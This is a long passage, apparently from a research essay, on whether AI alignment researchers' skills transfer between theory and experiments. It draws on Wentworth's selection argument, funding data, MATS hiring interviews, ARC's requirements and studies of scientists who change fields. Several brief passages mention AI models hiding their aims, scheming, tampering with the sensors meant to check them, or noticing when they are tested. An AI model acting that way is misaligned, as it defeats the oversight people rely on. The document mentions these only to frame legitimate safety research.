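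In the example, 30 theorists and three experimenters fail. If nobody records the failures, both directions appear to have a 100% success rate, and they would even if the true rate were 5%. Uneven reporting is worse. If half of the theorists' failures became public and none of the experimenters' did, theorists would seem to succeed 57% of the time (20 out of 35) and experimenters 100% of the time.

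Now suppose that 15 of the 20 successful theorists had trained as engineers before they did any theory. They may have relied on retained skill, so only the other five successes are evidence about transfer. To interpret those five, one would need to know how many theorists without engineering training had tried. Their success rate was 14% if 35 tried and 50% if ten did. Even 50% would be no evidence that theory had helped if half of similar newcomers from physics or finance also learned to run good experiments. The two experimenters who succeeded at theory might both have had doctorates in theoretical subjects, like Christiano and Hilton, which would leave no clear cases of transfer in that direction.

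Five attempts are too few to estimate experimenters' success rate with much precision. Two or more would succeed about 8% of the time even if the true rate were only 10%, and two or fewer would succeed about 6% of the time if it were 80%.

The people who try to move are also probably not typical, especially when moving is expensive. Experimenters who give up a good salary for theory may be much better suited to it than their colleagues, so a high success rate among them might reflect the cost of moving rather than how easily skills transfer.

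### Wentworth's selection account

John Wentworth, whose theory Duleba is studying, has suggested why people would leave some kinds of research more often than others. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AIs. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see, but whether they will help humanity survive is very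 hard to measure. Wentworth argues that, across a whole field, this process leaves most people working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

A count of moves would show that Alice left a largely theoretical problem and Bob stayed where he was. If they had swapped problems at the start, Bob would probably have left instead. Alice's departure is therefore evidence about the problem, but very little evidence about how useful her skills will be in her next job.

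The account predicts a flow from theory to experiments only if the hard problems are mostly theoretical. Wentworth says theorists aren't the only people who make progress on the hard problems. In the discussion under his post, he also exempted interpretability from much of his criticism, although he considered 90% of interpretability work worthless. Slow feedback may also sometimes keep people in theory, because although Alice noticed within months that she was stuck, a theorist with no clear test of success could take years to notice.

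Wentworth thinks AI companies apply a similar filter. In his story, the head of a company wants to build powerful AI quickly and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that building it quickly is incompatible with safety, while a generous reader could take the other to mean that doing so is sometimes a good idea. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views. If companies choose this way, the jobs they create will favour research that fits their plans, and people will move towards those jobs whatever their skills.

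Wentworth thinks selection can't explain everything, because newcomers also flinch from hard problems. His example is Carol, who is studying eliciting latent knowledge and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether any solution could work without accurate sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and returns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that the easier problem is a useful step or that future AIs will solve the harder one. Wentworth says that if someone refutes it, she will find another.

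This part of the account is hard to test because Carol's reasons could be sound, and someone who had carefully considered the hard problem and rejected it would give the same ones. Wentworth's main evidence is his own conversations with researchers. He also mentions a workshop on solving levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Participants apparently tended to make a simplifying assumption and then insist that the puzzle was impossible without it. One commenter doubted that researchers flinch in this way, since their colleagues admire people who point out new difficulties.

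Wentworth's third claim is that the people who see a way into the hard problems have roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, although they don't need the degree. He has only a bachelor's degree himself. He thinks the field recruits too many ordinary science and engineering students through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

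If he is right, most experimenters would be unable to move into theory because they lack earlier study. A physicist who had spent five years running experiments on language models should still make the move easily. The failure of Hebbar's inexperienced team at MIRI fits this claim, but it also fits the view that the problem was intractable for anyone.

### Replies to Wentworth

A later reviewer on the same site replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation. If one problem is ten times as important as another but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, she should choose the less important one, and a person who switches to it after six fruitless months has learned something useful. Wentworth would say that progress on the wrong problem is worth nothing, however likely it is. The dispute therefore depends on whether easier work helps solve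 the harder problems, and counting moves can't show whether it does.

The reviewer also said, without giving figures, that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. Wentworth argues that recruits flinch from the problems he considers hard because they aren't skilled enough. If they are more skilled than he thinks, something else must explain why so few work on those problems.

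One organiser of training programmes in France had tried something close to Wentworth's recruitment plan, seeking out medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the highly selective École normale supérieure. He found that the people who did well in the long run were those who were motivated, knew the arguments about AI risk and were willing to publish their work online, rather than the most brilliant students. His recruits were much younger than physics postdocs, so his experience doesn't refute Wentworth, but it does suggest that people need more than technical ability.

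The machine-learning researcher Leo Gao raised a different objection, that most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing to building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao replied that this had once been true of AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with scale. Gao's examples are good evidence that a field can progress while most of its members work on the wrong things, and that its members are poor judges of which work matters.

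None of these replies undermines the story of Alice and Bob. *The Field of AI Alignment* explicitly allows that the easy problems may be the right ones. Even then, people would leave the hard problems more often, which is enough to distort a count of moves. The claims about flinching and physics postdocs are much less secure, but the case against counting moves doesn't depend on them.

### Pay, jobs and funding

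Money gives people another reason to move. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) draws on 323 events in the field since 2005, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations, made up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% of those from 2024 to 2026. Technical safety, which is mostly empirical, made up about 60% in the later period.

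These percentages are rough because the earliest period contains only nine events, six of which make up the 67%, and because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly. Theory's share could also fall sharply without anyone changing fields, for example if a thousand new graduates went straight into experimental work and every theorist stayed in theory.

The same dataset contains no grants specifically for evaluations, the testing of what AI models can do, before 2024, but then has about $97 million, nearly all from 2024 and 2025 and mostly from governments. A theorist who lost a job in mid-2024 was therefore looking for work just as evaluations became one of the best-funded parts of the field. Meanwhile, donors had been losing interest in agent foundations since about 2020, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

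Grants can't explain every shift. Interpretability received only about $1 million of the grants that the dataset assigns to a topic, yet the number of papers on it rose from about 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. This is probably partly because AI companies employ many interpretability researchers directly, and the grant figures leave out their salaries. Those salaries, which few charities can match, are also likely to draw people towards experiments. But pay can't be why Christiano and Hilton left OpenAI for a small non-profit, so their moves are better evidence of what they believed than a move to a richer employer would be.

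A person who wants to retrain also needs funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. But Coefficient Giving usually finds its own recipients instead of taking applications. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, gives only about $3 million. An engineer who wants to spend a year studying mathematics may therefore have trouble finding support, even in a well-funded field. This could be changing, since the training organisation BlueDot Impact began making quick grants to individuals in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million by the end of the year.

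The UK government's AI Security Institute now offers grants for learning theory through its Alignment Project. It wants a theory of training that could forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, and argues that without one developers are working by trial and error. If more experimenters take up theory over the next few years, these grants may be the reason, so the increase alone would not show that experimental skills had become more useful for theoretical work.

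### Beliefs about what will help

Researchers also move because they change their minds about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a theorist thinks her programme needs ten years, and she lowers her estimate of the chance that she has that long from 60% to 15%. The programme is now worth about a quarter as much to her. She may leave it for empirical work even though she is as good at theory as ever and no better at experiments.

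A belief that time may be short can lead people away from theory or toward it. It contributed both to MIRI's decision to close its Agent Foundations team and to Christiano's return to ARC. The direction of a move therefore depends on what a person expects to work as well as on how much time they expect to have.

Many people expect alignment to advance through experiments. The widely read essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) expressed great respect for Christiano but doubted that his mathematical programme would succeed, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition. It predicted the same for alignment. This is a reasonable starting point, but the argument is weaker than it sounds, because trial and error works when developers can see a model getting better, and a model that hides its aims might not give them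 that feedback.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, said in an online discussion that she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical, measured both by hours and by how much credit the work would eventually deserve. Among researchers who shared her view of the problem, she tended to be more excited about those running experiments. She was sceptical of most theory she had seen, except ARC's, and noted that she was married to ARC's founder.

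Other participants disagreed strongly. One argued that five years of supposedly empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment. He also asked how Cotra could dismiss theory when theorists had identified the problem. Cotra replied that they deserved a lot of credit for that, but compared them to a company's founder, who may own only about 10% of it once it has grown large. She was much less enthusiastic about their attempts to solve the problem than about their description of it.

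Opinions like this matter more when the people who hold them control money. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. Longterm Wiki records that Open Philanthropy gave $28 million for such work that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Her views may have influenced that choice, though even a funder who liked theory might have wanted better tests when governments were asking for them. A theorist who moved to evaluations that year could have been following their own beliefs, a funder's or both.

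Even someone who agrees with Cotra might sensibly choose theory. In the debate over Wentworth's post, one commenter said that what matters is where an additional researcher would do the most good, and that theory was far more neglected. If 90% of the necessary work is empirical but 98% of researchers are already doing it, the next researcher may be more useful as a theorist. Whether a person accepts this argument doesn't depend on how well their skills would transfer.

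### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes usually operate at once, but each predicts something different.

| Main cause of the moves | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Money and jobs | Moves increase soon after funding does, in whichever direction it has grown. Success rates stay much the same, or fall as less committed people join in. |
| Shorter forecasts | Theorists leave for policy as well as for experiments, and those whose forecasts haven't changed mostly stay. |
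| Belief that experiments are more useful | People state the belief before they move, and those who come to doubt it move towards theory. |
| Lack of progress on hard problems | People leave hard experimental problems about as often as hard theoretical ones. Fewer leave if they have secure funding for several years. |
| Too little technical study | Among experimenters who try theory, earlier study predicts success, and years spent on experiments add little. |
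| Better transfer in one direction | Movers in one direction outperform similar newcomers by a wider margin than movers in the other direction do. |

The last comparison is the only one that measures transfer, and it requires data on everyone who tried to move. Grantmakers are well placed to collect this data because they hear from applicants before anyone knows how a move will turn out. They could record each applicant's earlier training and follow up with all of them, including newcomers from other fields, whether they succeeded or failed.

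The main obstacle to comparing success rates in the two directions would be the small number of people who move. Suppose theorists succeeded at experiments 40% of the time and experimenters succeeded at theory 20% of the time. That difference would matter a great deal to employers, but a study would need about 80 people moving in each direction to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Theory groups such as ARC are small, so it could take many years for 80 experimenters to try theory.

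## What employers and training programmes say about the two kinds of skill

Employers say whom they want to hire and how hard those people are to find, but they don't publish success rates for people who change fields. MATS, the fellowship for alignment researchers, has asked them twice. Its staff did 31 interviews of half an hour to two hours in the winter and spring of 2024, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, among others. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman did another 23 for MATS, mostly with people who lead teams or make hiring decisions.

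Both studies summarise impressions. MATS promised the 2024 interviewees anonymity and published what it took to be their collective view, so readers can't tell how many of them held a given opinion. MATS says the later study is not quantitative either, and that it chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. Neither study gives figures on how well people did after changing fields.

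The 2024 study also deliberately left out much theoretical research. It covered research on current and foreseeable AI technology, and it favoured theoretical approaches with a strong basis in experiment. MATS thought few jobs existed for people doing other kinds of theory. A small agent foundations group looking for mathematicians would probably have had little influence on the results.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

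MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and choose what to work on using their own models of how AI might develop. Iterators are strong experimenters who arrange their work so that each result quickly informs the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

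MATS named Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner as Connectors, and all four have moved between theory and experiments. Its main example of an Iterator was Ethan Perez, and it also named Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. It named no individual Amplifiers, but said they staff most organisations that recruit and train people for the field, including MATS.

These types don't correspond to theory and experiment. According to MATS, most Connectors know how to design and run experiments. Hubinger was arguably a Connector both when he wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* and when he worked on *Sleeper Agents*, though his methods changed when he moved to Anthropic. A mathematician who proves one lemma after another within somebody else's programme is doing theory much as an Iterator does experiments. MATS's claim that Connectors are hard to train is about the ability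 to work out which questions matter, which is only part of what a theorist does.

### How long each skill takes to learn

In 2024 MATS described a sharp asymmetry. Organisations could recruit Iterators from outside AI safety, although even capable ones might need six months or more of further training. Connectors were nearly impossible to recruit from outside, because by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. (Amplifiers were the easiest, and organisations often hired them with little previous exposure to the subject.)

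Interviewees repeatedly said that becoming a good Connector required regular argument with other people as well as study and experiments. The best people to argue with were short of time and often worked in offices closed to outsiders. A developing Connector might produce nothing useful for a long time, while an inexperienced Iterator could help almost at once on a team with many experiments to run, and would improve by running them. MATS concluded that it should serve Connectors more as a residency than as a bootcamp, and should put little weight on their short-term output.

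If this is right, moving from theory to experiments would be quicker than moving the other way. A theorist who already knows the arguments could become a useful experimenter in months, while an engineer who moved towards conceptual work would have to develop the skill that takes longer to learn.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because six months is roughly how long it takes to become a useful junior experimenter, whereas a Connector must have ideas that can redirect other people's research. Dovetail estimates that it takes six weeks to grasp the basic concepts of agent foundations, which is closer to a beginner's standard. The best experimenters also take years to develop, and MATS expects that some Iterators will never lead a team.

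Connectors may also seem scarce outside the field partly because nobody recognises them. The most widely accepted way to identify one was to have several experts talk with the person, usually over some weeks. A philosopher or physicist with the right ability but no contacts in Berkeley would rarely have those conversations.

MATS also had some reason to think that people can become Connectors by doing experiments. It decided to favour Iterators in its admissions partly because, with enough experience, they often suit roles designed for Connectors. It cited Perez as someone who had arguably developed robust research taste through experiments and discussion. This is the nearest that either study comes to claiming that experimental work builds conceptual skill. But MATS gave no figures, and experienced Iterators have usually spent years discussing AI safety with their colleagues, so they may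 have learned more from the discussions than from the experiments.

### Whom organisations wanted in 2024

Safety teams at the leading AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning, because they had long backlogs of experiments. Nearly every job there also required very good software skills, because many developers would struggle with the companies' enormous codebases. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, while those with ten to thirty gave priority to Amplifiers. Academics mainly wanted Iterators too, but they valued Connectors more than the leading AI companies did.

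Most small organisations had little use for another Connector because their founder already was one and they existed to pursue the founder's ideas. One interviewee said a new Connector's ideas "would have to be really good". A MATS staff member later said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem for anyone using the study to decide what the field needs, because the most valuable Connectors might be people who would start new organisations, and no current employer has a vacancy for them. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founders.

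A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the findings about AI companies, saying that the team considered managers its most important vacancy and that one of its best-known papers would have been impossible without engineers who could solve hard infrastructure problems. MATS replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team could urgently need one manager and still need more Iterators than managers overall.

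### What had changed by late 2025

Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, and expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more.

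This is only limited encouragement for theorists. Teichman used "Connector" to mean someone who creates an entirely new research paradigm, whereas MATS's earlier use of the term stressed the link between theory and experiment, so the two studies may not be measuring demand for the same people. Replying to a reader, he said AI companies wanted something like a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extremely good taste. Someone with excellent taste in theorems but no experience of experiments might not qualify. He also said MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. The new forecast runs to late 2027.

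Accounts differ on whether AI could make it easier for a theorist to become an experimenter. Introducing *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the host of The Cognitive Revolution says that coding agents are starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Teichman's interviewees suggested that AI might raise the standard people have to meet. Senior engineers notice when an agent has written badly designed code and correct it, while junior engineers often accept the code and build something that a colleague later has to rewrite. Both effects are plausible, since a theorist with a coding agent can produce an experiment quickly but may be unable to tell whether it works.

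Teichman also found that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they preferred to hire people who needed little supervision. They were most convinced by having worked with a candidate or by hearing from a trusted colleague who had. This puts people who change fields at a disadvantage whatever their ability. A theorist's referees are mostly other theorists, who can't say how she would handle a failed training run. An employer with no time to teach her might reject her even if it expected her to be excellent after a year.

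Similar barriers exist within empirical work. AI companies separate safety research from the job of building its results into products, where making a model less harmful must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman reports that nobody can learn this job outside the companies, and that they mostly fill it with their existing engineers. An experimenter from a non-profit might therefore find the job nearly as hard to get as a theorist would.

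In governance, the main gap was knowledge of institutions. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, what regulators could do, or how Congress differed from the executive branch. Interviewees thought people had to learn much of this from mentors and government internships, because it isn't written down. Successful candidates could also work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial victories. Teichman did fewer interviews on governance, but the findings fit MIRI's search for people with policy experience.

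### Whom theory groups hire

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its hiring requirements as its problems became more mathematical. When it published *ARC is hiring!* in early 2022, it had two researchers and was open to applicants with no research background. It said that applicants might be an especially good fit if they had thought a lot about alignment or already had ideas for solving ARC's main problem, even ideas that didn't work.

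When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023), its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It now had a greater need for people with a strong background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Applicants took a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, and also had a phone call and a day of interviews at the office.

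This complicates the claim that theorists must come from inside the field. Christiano and his colleagues had spent years thinking about alignment, but once they had expressed some of their questions as mathematics, a mathematician who had never thought about alignment could work on the answers. So outsiders may be able to enter formal theory about as easily as experimental work, if they already know the mathematics. Choosing the questions, however, seems to need long immersion in the field. ARC doesn't completely separate choosing questions from answering them. It wanted new staff to help set research priorities, and MATS lists among ARC's preferences that fellows can do productive research without a formal problem statement.

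*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's blog post, describes how quickly an outsider can start work there. The physicist had stopped following technical safety research closely after 2022 and had never been able to connect ARC's early ideas with experiments on real models. During a two-week visit in December 2025, ARC's staff found small projects that suited a background in statistical physics, and much of the work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. The visit was too short to show whether the physicist would have produced anything important. Victor Lecomte's case is stronger evidence, because he studied computational complexity at Stanford before turning to AI safety and went on to co-write ARC's 2026 paper on random networks. His skill seems to have transferred from one theoretical subject to another.

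The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had similar requirements recently. It says that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, and that experience of empirical machine learning is a plus but not a requirement. Its MATS fellows must know as much mathematics as a strong undergraduate at a top university, while basic machine-learning engineering, such as running experiments on small networks, is an optional extra. ARC evidently thinks that such experience helps a little, perhaps because experiments make people better theorists, or just because some of its projects need someone to write code to test an algorithm.

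Most of ARC's staff first came as visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks. A visit is a better test of someone changing fields than a CV, because ARC sees their work. But an engineer without theoretical training would have to get through the application first.

Other theorists have set stricter conditions. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, advertised for a collaborator who had already proved original and non-trivial theorems. MATS is more flexible about its theory track and gives more weight to evidence of hard formal work than to the subject. Strong candidates for the track have come from formal philosophy and economic theory as well as mathematics and physics.

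One group of mentors on that track studies how networks trained to predict text come to represent beliefs about the process that produced it. The group wants applicants with substantial experience in either research or engineering, and teaches the necessary theory at the start of the programme. An engineer who did well there would be a good example of retraining, and perhaps also of skill transfer if their engineering experience led to ideas that the mathematicians had missed.

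Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks, divides its work between mathematicians and engineers. In January 2026, it was advertising for engineers to run experiments on models with around 100 billion parameters and help turn theoretical insights into research tools. Applicants needed some familiarity with its research but no deep knowledge of the theory. Mathematicians and engineers who work on the same project have less need to learn each other's jobs, which may be another reason so few people move between theory and experiment.

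### Interpretability and other empirical work

Neel Nanda's interpretability team argued in 2025 that interpretability skills carry over to other empirical safety problems. Someone who makes such a move still writes code, runs experiments on models and gets quick feedback, which makes it a useful contrast with moves between empirical and theoretical research. MATS says that Nanda's fellows might, for example, look for signs of deception inside a model, investigate why it did something alarming, or use interpretability to stop it from realising it is being tested.

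Nanda's claim is plausible. He has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, so he has had many chances to see how people adapt. But he chose those fellows, and he would naturally like to think that the skills he teaches are widely useful. Even if he is right, a theorist would still have to learn the coding and experimental practice that his fellows carry from one problem to the next.

Interpretability may still be the part of empirical work where a theorist's mathematics is most welcome. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), an unsigned analysis of applications for summer 2026, covers eight groups of mentors in empirical interpretability, not including Nanda's. With other scores held equal, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds of being shortlisted. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in machine-learning engineering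 had only about 1.3 times the odds. These estimates are rough, because the mentors shortlisted just 41 people and the analysis had complete scores for only about half of the applicants. They suggest that interpretability mentors look for mathematical ability. Shlegeris, however, entered the field because he had that ability, and decided that it was far from the most useful skill for the work.

### Why demand for a skill doesn't measure its transfer

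The number of jobs advertised for empirical and theoretical researchers reflects how much work is waiting and how many people can already do it. It doesn't show whether skill in one kind of research transfers to the other, just as a hospital's advertisement for 50 nurses and one surgeon doesn't show that surgeons make bad nurses or that nursing is poor preparation for surgery.

Demand for Iterators and Connectors can change without any change in how easily people learn the other kind of skill. AI companies wanted Iterators in 2024 because they had more experiments than people to run them. If a thousand good experimenters had applied the next month, demand would have fallen, but theorists would have found it no harder to learn to run experiments. If AI systems take over most of that work by 2027, employers may want more Connectors even if no experimenter has become better at theory.

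Job requirements are somewhat more informative. ARC is willing to hire people without machine-learning experience, which shows that it thinks theorists can manage without it. The AI companies insist on software skills, so they evidently won't accept mathematics as a substitute. To learn about transfer, one would have to ask employers to choose between two equally good engineers, one of whom had also spent three years on theory. A consistent preference for that person would suggest that employers believe theory adds something, though they could be wrong.

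What employers and training programmes believe about these skills can be wrong. In 2024 MATS suggested that, of two people with the same score on a standard coding test, the one who finished faster was the stronger Iterator. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) compares scores on that test with applicants' outcomes in three cohorts. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% if scores had made no difference. But among those who got in, the correlations between test scores and mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

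These correlations show that a quality can strongly predict who gets a place but barely predict who does best among those admitted. Coding may still be useful. MATS had already rejected most of the weak coders, and the weak coders it admitted presumably had other strengths that made up for their scores. The correlations also rest on only 57, 70 and 71 fellows, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

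Mentors' ratings are also imprecise. Mentors score fellows separately on qualities such as technical skill and knowledge of AI safety, but MATS (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in these scores. This suggests that each score largely reflects an overall impression. Employers probably can't distinguish these abilities in an interview if mentors can't easily do so over ten weeks of supervision.

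### What MATS's alumni data can show

MATS had 446 alumni by the start of 2026, enough to make it one of the best sources on people who change fields, but its 2024 alumni survey didn't separate theorists from experimenters or ask how many had switched. The survey went to alumni of the first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently.

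A few of the comments mention drawbacks. Without MATS, one alumnus would probably have spent more time learning to code, which they thought wouldn't have been useful for ARC but might have been useful later. Another, a former machine-learning engineer, would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, which involved harder technical problems. People who change direction may keep the skills they had, but they give up the further progress they would have made.

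A second survey, conducted in autumn 2025 or shortly before, had 123 respondents. MATS broke down the results by cohort, but again not by theory and experiment, and warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. A fellow who moved successfully from theory to experiments might therefore owe the new job as much to an introduction as to anything learned.

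The application figures do distinguish between tracks. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, with 1,683 expressing interest in the empirical track and 687 in theory. Applicants could choose more than one track, and these two numbers add up to 167 more than the total, so at least 167 people chose both. By the same arithmetic, at least 17 of the 126 people who received offers had chosen both. But these figures measure interest, not moves. A new mathematics graduate could choose both tracks without having done either kind of research, and an experimenter who wanted to try theory might choose only one.

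MATS could probably count moves between empirical and theoretical research itself, since it has records of applicants' earlier experience, their mentors' ratings and, for many, their later jobs. It could then compare empirical-track fellows who had done theoretical research with fellows who had similar engineering skills but no theoretical research experience. Because the ratings distinguish so little between abilities, it would do better to ask outside specialists to judge the fellows' finished work without knowing their backgrounds.

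## Studies of scientists who change field

Even MATS has probably trained few people who have moved between theory and experiments. In larger sciences, thousands of people change subject, and studies of how they fare give a rough baseline for how much a researcher's work suffers after a move. Psychologists have instead tested whether practice at one task improves performance at another.

### The pivot penalty

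The largest study of this kind is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2025. They measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that the same person's recent papers cite:

distance = 1 − (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

p lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and q lists this for the earlier papers. Suppose a biologist has recently cited journals A and B equally often, and her new paper cites B and C equally often. Half of her references overlap, and the distance is 0.5. The distance would be 0 if she cited the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if she cited only journals that were new to her.

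Hill and colleagues applied this measure to more than 25 million papers. They counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were high-impact, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. This gap appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. Patents showed a similar gap when inventors moved into unfamiliar technologies.

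Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to try something new, so in a simple comparison their existing troubles could look like an effect of moving. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person. They also studied two kinds of events that researchers hadn't chosen: retractions, which may force scientists building on the retracted paper to change direction, and the pandemic, which in 2020 drew people from many fields into research on COVID-19. In both cases, larger moves were still associated with lower impact. This makes it less likely that selection alone explains the lower impact, but the cause remains unclear because citations depend on how well known an author is as well as on how good the work is. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as consistent with a researcher's expertise,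 reputation and contacts all remaining tied to the old field.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of an earlier version of the study, argued that the study had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of its results. Timing matters for career planning because the study's measure compares each paper with the author's recent work, so someone who changed field ten years ago and stayed there no longer counts as having moved. The penalty therefore applies mostly to the first few papers after a move, and a researcher might recover from it later.

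The reputational part of the penalty is probably smaller in alignment. A biologist who starts publishing in economics is unknown to her new readers, whereas many experimenters already knew of Turner and Hubinger and had debated their theories before the two took up experiments.

### Doctoral applicants who change discipline

Xiang and colleagues looked for a similar penalty among people who had little expertise or reputation to lose. They analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's most recent degree was in a different speciality from the programme. The team measured the distance between two specialities by how much the wording of their research abstracts differed. The average move scored 0.305, about the distance from physics to astronomy.

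An average move was associated with a 0.80-percentage-point lower chance of admission, a relative fall of 5.3% from the overall admission rate of 15%. This estimate comes from comparing applicants to the same programme in the same year, adjusting for grades, test scores, research experience and demographic characteristics. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate average, on a four-point scale, was associated with about the same fall.

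This penalty is small, and it may depend more on whether someone changes speciality than on how far they move. Before the adjustments for grades and other characteristics, applicants who had made shorter-than-average moves were 1.4 points less likely to get in than applicants who had stayed in their speciality, and those who had made longer moves were 1.2 points less likely.

A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the target field seemed to reduce the penalty for an average move by 74%, from 1.1 percentage points to about 0.3. The difference was not statistically significant under the main measure of distance, but it was under the two alternative measures.

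A letter from someone in the new field could help an applicant for several reasons, so its effect does not establish that contacts matter more than skill. The committee might simply trust a colleague's word. The letter might give it good evidence of ability that the applicant had all along. Or the applicant might have spent a year learning the new field in the recommender's laboratory, in which case the letter is a sign of retraining. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show committees applications that differ only in the recommender's field.

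Contacts are a less convincing explanation for what happened after admission. At any given time, enrolled students who had made an average move were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than similar students who hadn't changed speciality, though the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 19%. This figure combines students who took longer with students who never finished. Departments had already admitted these students, so gaps in coursework and technical background seem more likely to have held them back than a lack of contacts. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the students might also have been less attached to the discipline or more easily tempted by something new.

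The same students published about as much as their classmates and received about as many citations. The team also found no reliable evidence that these students were more likely to end up in the top fifth of their year for publications or citations. That counts against the idea that outsiders fail more often but make up for it with a few exceptional successes.

The publication data are rough, since the team matched students to papers by name and assumed that the 28% it couldn't find had published nothing. The admitted students who changed field may also have been unusually strong, because the committees had been harder on such applicants. If so, the disadvantage of changing field is probably larger than these figures suggest.

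The students seem to have lost time without doing noticeably worse research, which fits a period of retraining better than a lasting handicap. They are more like new graduates choosing between theory and experiments than like Christiano, who had years of empirical work behind him. The finding about recommenders is still useful to someone like Kwa, since Teichman's interviews for MATS suggested that employers rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. A theorist who does a short project with an experimenter gets both some practice and someone suitable to recommend them.

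### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Most people who change field choose to do so, but the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied mathematicians who came under sudden pressure to move. After 1992, more than 1,000 mathematicians, about 10% of the total, left the former Soviet Union, and roughly a third of them settled in the United States. The Soviet government had isolated its mathematicians for decades, and they had developed their own specialities. Differential equations, for example, accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5% of American ones. Some American mathematicians therefore faced many accomplished new competitors while others faced few, and neither group had chosen its field with this in mind.

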